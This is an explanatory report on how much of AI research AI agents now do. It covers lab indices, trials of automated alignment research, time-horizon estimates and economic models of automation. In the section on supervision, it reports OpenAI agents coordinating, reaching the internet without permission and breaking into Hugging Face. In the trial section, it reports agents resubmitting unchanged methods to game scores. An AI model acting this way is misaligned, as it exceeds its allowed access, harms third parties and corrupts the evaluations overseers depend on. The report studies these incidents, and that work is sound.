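Suppose every research project takes two days of a researcher's time. One day goes on work that agents could take over, such as writing code and running experiments, and the other on work they can't, such as choosing the question and judging the answer. Without AI, 100 researchers finish 50 projects a day. A tool that makes them 1.5 times as productive at everything raises this to 75.

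If the researchers instead have 1,000 agents, each of which can do a fifth as much coding and experimenting as a researcher, the agents can together do the work of 200 people, enough for 200 projects a day. But the 100 researchers, who now spend all their time on questions and judgements, can handle only 100 projects a day. The laboratory therefore finishes 100 a day, and half of the agents' capacity goes unused.

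| Arrangement | Projects finished per day | With twice the agents | With twice the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers without AI | 50 | – | 100 |
| 100 researchers with a 1.5× tool | 75 | – | 150 |
| 100 researchers, 1,000 agents able to do half the work | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 researchers, 1,000 agents able to do nine tenths of the work | 150 | 250 | 200 |

When agents can do half the work, the laboratory produces more than the tool, but its output still depends on the number of researchers, and another 1,000 agents would not increase it. When agents can do 90% of the work, output begins to rise with inference compute. Doubling the number of agents then adds 100 projects a day, while doubling the number of researchers adds only 50.

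The table leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work. If checking took a quarter of a day per project, the laboratory whose agents do half the work would finish 80 projects instead of 100. If it took more than a third of a day, the researchers would finish more projects with the tool. The example also assumes that extra coding can never make up for missing judgement, which is the harshest case.

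### Why twice the agents do less than twice the work

In the example, 1,000 agents do 1,000 times as much as one. In practice, some of them would repeat what others had done. Economists account for this duplication by assuming that the elasticity of progress with respect to research labour is less than one. At 0.7, doubling the workforce multiplies progress by 1.6, and a tenfold workforce multiplies it by five. The historical evidence on the value is inconclusive. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Duplication cannot raise the elasticity above one, but the rapid growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates.

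Copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do, because they have the same training and read the same papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to train faults out of small language models. One fault was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For this fault, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. The range of ideas narrowed slightly while the scores kept rising, so refining one good method many times was still useful.

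The agents also read one another's results on a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the team working on sycophancy achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even when agents cooperate, the gains from adding more of them can be small. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces a setting called "ultra", which puts four agents on a task by default. On three benchmarks, covering web research, security and command-line work, switching to ultra removed between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the failures. Some tasks, such as a three-month training run, gain nothing from being divided among more agents, because the work has to happen in order.

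People also have to check much of what agents produce. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, and employees working with Claude come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If 1,000 agents each handed in four results a day, and each result took half an hour to check, the checking would take 2,000 hours a day, but 100 researchers working eight-hour days have only 800. AI can do part of the checking. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some safety research is so hard to judge that people and agents both miss its systematic errors. On such work, more agents might only make a laboratory more confident in a wrong answer.

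Agents need supervision while they work, too. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be doing cybersecurity tests separately began coordinating over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computation going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell sharply while the company's teams adapted.

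Agents are cheap by the hour. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's inference, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers. Total spending grows because people run so many agents. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, nearly six times the cost of a human researcher's eight-hour day at $150 an hour.

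The agents' experiments may cost more than the agents. Chen and colleagues allowed each method one graphics processor (GPU) for about half an hour, so 150 attempts at a problem needed only 75 GPU-hours. They expect some faults to show up only in work that lasts for days, which would make each test far more expensive. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips also has to give up experiments to run more agents. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, adds that if compute stays scarce, people will still have to argue over which projects get it, and that this will be much harder to automate than coding.

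### How laboratories use agents now

The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This partly reflects a small start, since the share must have begun at 1% or less to grow that much without exceeding 100%. Agents' token use inside the company grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

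By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. A workday here is eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working round the clock for each person. The figure measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full workday.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. But when OpenAI looked at tasks that agents had completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, it found that someone had to intervene at least once in over half of them. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those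 with unclear outcomes. A researcher who may have to intervene has to keep track of the task, so even most of these successes fell somewhere between supervised and delegated work.

The mix of tasks is also changing. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they were using agents noticeably more for technical help and for monitoring experiments, and one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. That output was measured in tokens, which understates planning because plans take few words, but OpenAI also reports that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

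Some delegated jobs are substantial. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT‑5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, made itself cheaper to run. Sol rewrote kernels, the core programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model that predicts the main model's next words, and dealt with hardware failures during the draft model's training. OpenAI says the work on the draft model made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If agents get the same benefit, the same chips can run about 15% more of them, so Sol's work has increased the amount of AI labour available.

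According to The Decoder, Sol also autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded instruction (post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text). However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Sol's 81-page safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), does not mention this. The system card also places Sol and the two smaller models in its family below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

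In June, Anthropic described agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, but it did not say how many there were. By Anthropic's own later measure, AI did 26% of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision.

### Trials with a score and trials without one

Agents have done best in trials where a program can score the result. Anthropic published one such trial in April 2026, on the AI safety problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule.

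Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten faults in models, including deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. A separate program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, so raising a model's score from 40% to 70% counted as closing half. The agents never saw the test questions. The program also disqualified any method that made the model measurably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a further test that the agents hadn't been told about.

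Twenty-eight safety researchers then had up to eight hours each to write down a method of their own. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers covered, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they had about 150 scored attempts at each fault and could learn from every one, while the researchers never saw a result. On three of the seven faults, no human method both passed the check on general abilities and improved the score. Another 60 runs were a better test of human guidance. The agents started from a researcher's idea in half of these runs and did no better than when they chose their own.

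The trial also showed why these agents need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

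Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 two research questions whose answers no program could score. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and internet access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

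The agent did nearly all the engineering unaided, from repairing GPU servers to running hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent's opening ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, but it handled their failure badly. On the tabular question, it tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, mostly using artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work. AI review gave the paper a weak reject in all ten rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It finished with 59% of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the same question to GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, that agent found a real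 dataset to work with but otherwise failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as the paper discloses. But the grades were so low that a modest bias would hardly change the verdict. A more serious flaw is that the agent had to deliver a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Newer models may do better, although Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

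The same model therefore chose reasonable starting points in both trials but succeeded in only one. Much of the difference probably comes from how much human time it took to sort good results from bad. Chen's agents could make 150 attempts at a fault and use a score to keep the best, which took almost no human time. An expert needs days to grade an open-ended paper properly, so nobody could grade 150 papers to find the best one. A reliable AI reviewer would remove this obstacle. The agent's own reviewer rightly rejected every draft, but neither paper deserved acceptance, so the trial didn't test whether the reviewer would recognise a good one.

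### One task at a time

AI changes from a research tool to autonomous labour task by task, as agents become able to finish each task alone and its results become easy to check. Kernel-writing changed early because a program can test whether a kernel is correct and time how fast it runs. Many four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI have only partly made this change. In the NeurIPS trial, the agent could not reliably tell whether an experiment had failed because the idea was wrong or because the test was poor. Ball also thinks AI research is unlikely to be automated in one recognisable event.

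How much the remaining human work matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents already do this kind of work well. Ball imagines a laboratory in which 800 people look for gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. Agents could take over much of the first group's work, but they would help the second group mainly by testing ideas that people had thought of. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the real proportions, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

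At OpenAI the change has been quick. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked, but by mid-August they ran for three times as many. OpenAI doesn't expect research to speed up in proportion, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and increasingly limit how fast research can go.

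## How much of AI research is automated now

Published figures for the share of AI research that AI performs range from zero to more than 90%, even within one company. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things, such as lines of code or hours of staff time, and are based on different standards for how much of a task AI must do before the task counts.

### Shares of code

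Code is the easiest part of AI research to count because companies already record every change to it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, it was over 80%.

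Anthropic's figure covers lines of code that went into its production codebase and can be traced to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The narrower figure may be a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other software, not people.

People can write as much code as before even when Claude writes most of the total, because the total has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none. If Claude wrote 80% of the 2026 code, the engineer wrote 1.6 times as much as in 2024, and if Claude wrote 90%, the engineer wrote 0.8 times as much. Much of Claude's code may therefore add to what people write rather than replace it.

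A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that the "fraction of work done by AIs" does not reflect how AI changes which work a company does. An Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 gives some idea of the size of this effect. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, respondents used Claude in 60% of their work, and 27% of that Claude-assisted work was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Without those tasks, they would have used Claude in about 52% of their work.

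Writing code is only part of research. If researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code, an AI that does 80% of the coding does about a fifth of their work.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic published an index intended to cover all of the company's AI R&D. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that they divided the work of developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the evidence came from internal records, including Slack messages.

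The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, or "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

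In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3 itself. None of it was at AL5.

| Measure | What counts as AI's share | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code share | New code that AI generated | Code | 50% |
| Anthropic's code share | Production code traceable to Claude | Lines | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic's staff survey | Work in which people say they use Claude | Self-reported work | 60% (August 2025) |
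| Index, AL3 and above | AI does at least large parts under close direction | Staff time | Over 90% (August 2026) |
| Index, AL4 and above | AI does most of the task under supervision | Staff time | 26% (August 2026) |
| Index, AL5 | AI does everything | Staff time | 0% (August 2026) |

Accounts differ on when the rise to 26% began. Mint reports a share of less than 1% in February, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, citing The Washington Post, puts it at effectively zero that month. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues including Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes a rise from 1% to 26% between March and August. Both versions are right if the share was just under 1% in February and about 1% in March. The choice of month makes little difference, since the average gain is about four percentage points a month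 from February and five from March.

The choice of weights matters more. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on coding and 50 on choosing experiments, and AI then takes the lead on coding, so that people spend only five hours supervising it. AI leads 50% of the work under the old weights but only 9% under weights based on the new hours, because coding now takes up just 5 of the team's 55 hours. An index that regularly updates its staff-time weights would therefore understate automation where AI had saved the most time.

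Staff time also doesn't measure importance. An hour spent deciding what goes into the next large training run counts the same as an hour spent tidying up a script. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on an outside review of Anthropic and found that people remained in control, with AI helping mainly as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These findings are consistent with the 26%, but they suggest that Claude leads on the less important tasks.

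Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a model might overrate work by its own model family or miss AI contributions that nobody had mentioned on Slack.

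### How a cut-off turns steady progress into a jump

An index that counts only tasks above a cut-off can jump even while AI improves at a constant pace. Suppose each task is scored from 0 to 100 by how much of it AI can do unaided, and AI "leads" a task once its score reaches 75. In February, a laboratory's tasks have scores spread evenly between 50 and 70, and every score rises by three points a month.

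| Month | Average score | Share of tasks that AI leads |
|---|---|---|
| December | 54 | 0% |
| February | 60 | 0% |
| April | 66 | 5% |
| June | 72 | 35% |
| August | 78 | 65% |
| October | 84 | 95% |

The average score rose by six points every two months throughout. The right-hand column does not show the earlier gains because no task had yet reached 75, so someone who saw only that column would think that AI had suddenly become useful in spring.

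The share climbs faster when the tasks' scores are closer together, so the slope of such an index depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the speed of AI progress. In this example, the scores span 20 points, and the share rises by 15 percentage points a month while tasks are crossing the cut-off. If the scores spanned 60 points, the share would rise by only five percentage points a month.

Anthropic's index could be on a stretch like this, since about two thirds of the work is one level below the cut-off. If most of that work is near the top of AL3, Claude could lead most of Anthropic's R&D within months, even if AI doesn't improve any faster. If most of it is near the bottom, the index could stall while the models keep improving. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases. A sharp rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that AI research has crossed a threshold.

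Clustering also magnifies errors in the ratings. In the table, a rater who scored every task five points too high in June would report that AI led 60% of tasks, when the true share was 35%.

Anthropic's data on coding sessions have a similar cut-off. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A session that needed one small correction counts the same as a complete failure, so some of this rise may have come from small improvements on tasks Claude could already almost do.

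### Inferring the share from time horizons

Tadepalli wanted to know how quickly AI takes over research tasks, as one input to a model of when the feedback loop sustains itself. The index was of no use for this, because Anthropic has not published its task list or the rating of each task. Tadepalli instead worked out the rate from METR's time horizons, using four assumptions:

- The difficulty of a task is the time that a human expert needs for it.
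- A model can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it.
- Tasks count by the hours they take, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks.
- Long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by the same fraction every time that length doubles.

Together these give a simple formula for the share of work that only people can do:

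human-only share = constant × (time horizon)^−k

The exponent k, called the tail index, describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31. At that value, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^−1.31, or about 0.40, so AI becomes able to do about 60% of the remaining work. If half the work is human-only at the start, one doubling leaves 20% and a second leaves 8%. In this model, the human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so full automation never happens.

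The estimate of k is based on little data. Tadepalli began with the 96 tasks in METR's test suite for which skilled people had recorded a time. The fit uses only the 15 that took more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5. Starting the fit at one hour lowers k to 0.52, which means a doubling automates only 30% of the remainder. Data from a METR study of open-source developers raise k to 1.87, or 73% per doubling, but METR had asked those developers to contribute tasks of two hours or less, so long tasks were bound to be rare. Tadepalli treats 0.52 to 1.87 as the plausible range.

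Neither Tadepalli nor Anthropic compares this rate with the index. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, they would double about 1.4 times in six months, which should cut the human-only share by about 70%. But over the six months from February, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about 25%, from just over 99% to 74%.

The starting month can't explain a gap this large, since even a five-month period gives a predicted fall of about 65%. With the lowest plausible k, the predicted fall over six months is still 40%. It drops to 28% only if we also use the slower doubling time of 196 days, which METR measured from 2019 to 2025.

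### Why the index rose more slowly

Tadepalli's share measures what AI can do, while Anthropic's measures how much of the work AI leads. Teams need time to give an agent access to their systems, write tests for its work and learn when to trust it. But a constant delay would not by itself explain the gap. If the human-only share always fell by 70% in six months, an index that lagged by a few months would also fall by 70%, only later. The delay would help explain the gap if the human-only share had been falling more slowly before, and there is reason to think it was.

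METR's usual horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and few researchers would let an agent lead on work that it gets wrong half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best model in early 2026 could handle only tasks of about an hour and ten minutes, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. This stricter horizon has grown at the same rate as the usual one, so it would have reached about three hours by August. Tasks of up to four hours make up only 26% of the hours in the part of METR's suite that Tadepalli used.

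By this estimate, AI could reliably do less than 26% of the suite's work in August and had not yet reached the steep part of the curve, where each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work. The match with Anthropic's 26% is a coincidence, because METR's tasks are not a sample of Anthropic's work. But a stricter standard of reliability could explain the whole gap. If it does, the index is about to rise faster.

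Real research is messier than METR's tasks, which have a clear scope and automatic scoring. METR rates tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and Tadepalli reports that the average task in METR's suite has only 3.2 of them and that none has more than eight. In a laboratory, a decision that takes an expert ten minutes may be harder for AI than two days of coding. If so, how long a task takes an expert is a poor guide to what AI will take over next.

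Anthropic has tested one such kind of decision. It showed various models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. People may still be making short decisions like these long after AI can complete week-long coding tasks.

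Two readings of the index are not enough to show the shape of its curve. If the share of work that Claude doesn't lead keeps falling by 25% every six months, Claude will lead about 45% of the work in February 2027 and 59% that August. If that share falls at Tadepalli's rate from now on, Claude will lead almost 80% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends to keep publishing the index. The next reading should help distinguish between these two projections, provided that Anthropic changes neither the categories nor the way it rates them.

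### What laboratories could publish, and what they do

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects. Some concern only human oversight, such as how often monitoring systems catch an AI instructed to sabotage an experiment. The table lists the ten that are relevant to how much of the research AI does.

| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | What is public |
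|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Higher scores | Laboratories publish them with most new models |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone does best | Occasional studies |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | Faster decline | Mainly outside estimates |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Wider use, larger gains | Occasional figures from Anthropic |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | AI helps to set priorities | General statements |
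| How researchers divide their time | Less execution, more checking | Very little; Anthropic's index uses it only for weights |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Fewer staff, wider spread | Outside estimates of staff numbers |
| How laboratories divide their compute | More inference for internal use | Growth rates from OpenAI; safety's share from Anthropic |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Rising share | Very little |
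| What AI may do without approval | Longer list of actions | Very little |

Laboratories mostly publish indicators that are easy to produce and make their models look good, such as test scores. Current tests mainly cover software engineering, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues want more of them to cover the choice of research ideas. They rate the number of researchers, the division of compute and the share of spending as relatively easy for a company to track. A company's finance and infrastructure departments already have most of these figures, so it would only have to compile them.

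No single indicator reliably shows how much of AI research is automated. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown quickly, which on its own would suggest that AI is replacing nobody. OpenAI's use of compute for internal coding agents has surged, which suggests the opposite. Both trends can occur together if a company hires people to direct agents. Compute's share of spending could also rise simply because a laboratory trains larger models. In their paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues therefore call for R&D spending to be broken down further into people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI as research labour.

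Some companies have described their use of AI without giving figures. OpenAI says that its staff use AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", and Google says that AI contributes to almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". A task counts towards such claims as soon as AI has had any part in it, so they can't be used to track further increases in how much of the work AI does.

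*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring the automation of AI R&D and depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators the company must report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report commercially sensitive indicators to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

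Anthropic has urged other laboratories to publish measurements like its own. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' access to its systems and data. With that access, evaluators could rate a sample of the 378 categories by hand and compare their ratings with Claude's.

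## How the automated share translates into research output

If the automated share of a laboratory's research rises by ten percentage points every year, its output will probably grow unevenly. The tasks that AI cannot yet do take up more and more of the remaining time, so a ten-point gain saves little time at first and a great deal later. The size of the later savings depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

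### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, considered how much faster a program can run if only part of it can be divided among many processors. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI learns to do 50 of them in no time at all. The other 50 hours remain, so the laboratory finishes projects twice as fast. In general, the largest possible speed-up is

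speed-up = 1 / (1 − automated share)

This gives 2 at a share of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

If the automated share starts at zero and rises by ten points a year, output grows by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth, 50% in the eighth and 100% in the ninth. Growth speeds up because the same ten points make up more of the remaining work each year, from a tenth in the first year to half in the ninth.

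The share in this formula has to be based on working hours before automation. The team whose 100-hour week shrank to 55 hours once AI led on coding sped up by a factor of 1.8, but the 9% share based on the new hours would give only 1.1. Supervision also limits the speed-up at high shares. If checking each automated task takes people a tenth of the time the task originally took, even complete automation makes research only ten times faster.

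### Making up for a scarce task

Amdahl's law assumes that extra work on the automated tasks is useless. In practice, a laboratory that can write code at almost no cost might run experiments that were previously not worth the programming time, and so find good ideas while choosing experiments less carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra automated work can replace other work in this way.

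In a hypothetical laboratory, coding and choosing experiments are equally important, and the laboratory starts to do ten times as much coding but no more choosing. If σ is zero, output does not change, because choosing experiments limits it. If σ is 0.61, output rises to 2.1 times its old level, and even unlimited coding would raise it to only three times the old level. If σ is one or more, output would grow without limit as coding increased.

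Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, put this idea into a model of automation. Production consists of many tasks, machines can do some of them, and σ is below one, so that no task is dispensable. They applied the model both to ordinary goods and to research. Tadepalli adapts it to AI research, with inference compute in the role of machinery:

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

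Here R is research output, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and L is the number of human researchers. X is the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. The first term in the brackets comes from the automated tasks and the second from the tasks that only people can do. The formula applies while each automated task gets more labour than each task that only people can do.

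Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and AI labour equal to 1,000 more, AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is 0.61. The researchers move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human work as before. This alone doubles output. Each automated task now gets 20 times as much work as before, or ten times as much as each human task. As in the coding example, a tenfold surplus on half of the tasks multiplies output by 2.1. Together, the two effects raise output to about 4.3 times its original level. If σ were zero, the surplus would add nothing, and output would only double.

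More AI labour helps less and less, because the human tasks hold it back. However much there is, output cannot exceed

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law multiplied by the number of researchers. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the researchers would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
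| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

In both columns the ceiling rises slowly and then steeply, but the columns differ by a factor of 37 in the last row. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for research tasks. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy. GATE and similar models base their values on how easily firms across the whole economy replace workers with machines. Tadepalli treats any value from 0 to 0.83 as possible, and at 0.83, automating half of the tasks could multiply output by up to 59.

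### Cheap but narrow, or broad but costly

In the model, research can stall in two ways. The first is that AI is cheap to run but can do only some of the tasks. In the laboratory with half of its tasks automated, increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 times the staff raises output only from 4.3 to 5.5 times the original level, and no further increase can raise it past 5.9 times. Aghion and colleagues connect this with the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve take up more of it and hold back overall growth. Similarly, coding could become a trivial part of a laboratory's costs, with choosing experiments accounting for nearly all of them.

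The cost of running AI can also limit research output, even when AI can do many tasks. Suppose the laboratory has 100 researchers and only enough inference compute for AI to do the work of 50 more. Its output cannot exceed that of 150 researchers, even if AI can do every task. It reaches this limit once AI can do a third of the tasks. Automating the other two thirds adds nothing, because each new task would take compute away from the tasks AI already does. Aghion and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary machinery, where automation concentrates people on fewer tasks but spreads a fixed stock of machines over more.

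Output therefore rises steeply near the end only if AI labour is abundant by then. With σ at 0.61 and AI labour ten times the staff, raising the automated share from 80% to 90% increases output from 9.9 to 11 times the original level. With AI labour a thousand times the staff, the same change increases output from 52 to about 210 times the original level. A laboratory that could run 20 million AI researchers, the number that Chan and colleagues consider possible, would have more than enough. But a laboratory that automated its last tasks with expensive models might see little change at first, and a large increase in output only as those models became cheaper to run.

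### Weak links in the wider economy

The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from outside AI research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar model to the American economy, with σ set at 0.3. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

They point out that a computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily have replaced everything else, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it. The fall suggests firms ran into other limits first.

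Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines added little to growth unless firms also used them for new tasks. The estimate depends on data about which tasks firms had automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they describe as heroic. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss falls to 57%, which is still most of the growth.

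They then consider making automated work infinitely productive. For software, which makes up about 2% of the economy, this would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5. For cognitive work worth a third of the economy, it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3. These gains are much smaller than the ceilings for AI research, partly because σ is lower and partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If workers whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining tasks, as Tadepalli assumes, automating a third of the work would raise output by almost 80% at the same elasticity. That assumption is more plausible inside a laboratory, where a researcher who no longer writes code can plan experiments instead, than across an economy, where a programmer would have to become a nurse.

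In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation speeds up the search for ideas, which leads to more automation, yet growth accelerates slowly. If AI continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates a weak link with computers that invert matrices quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

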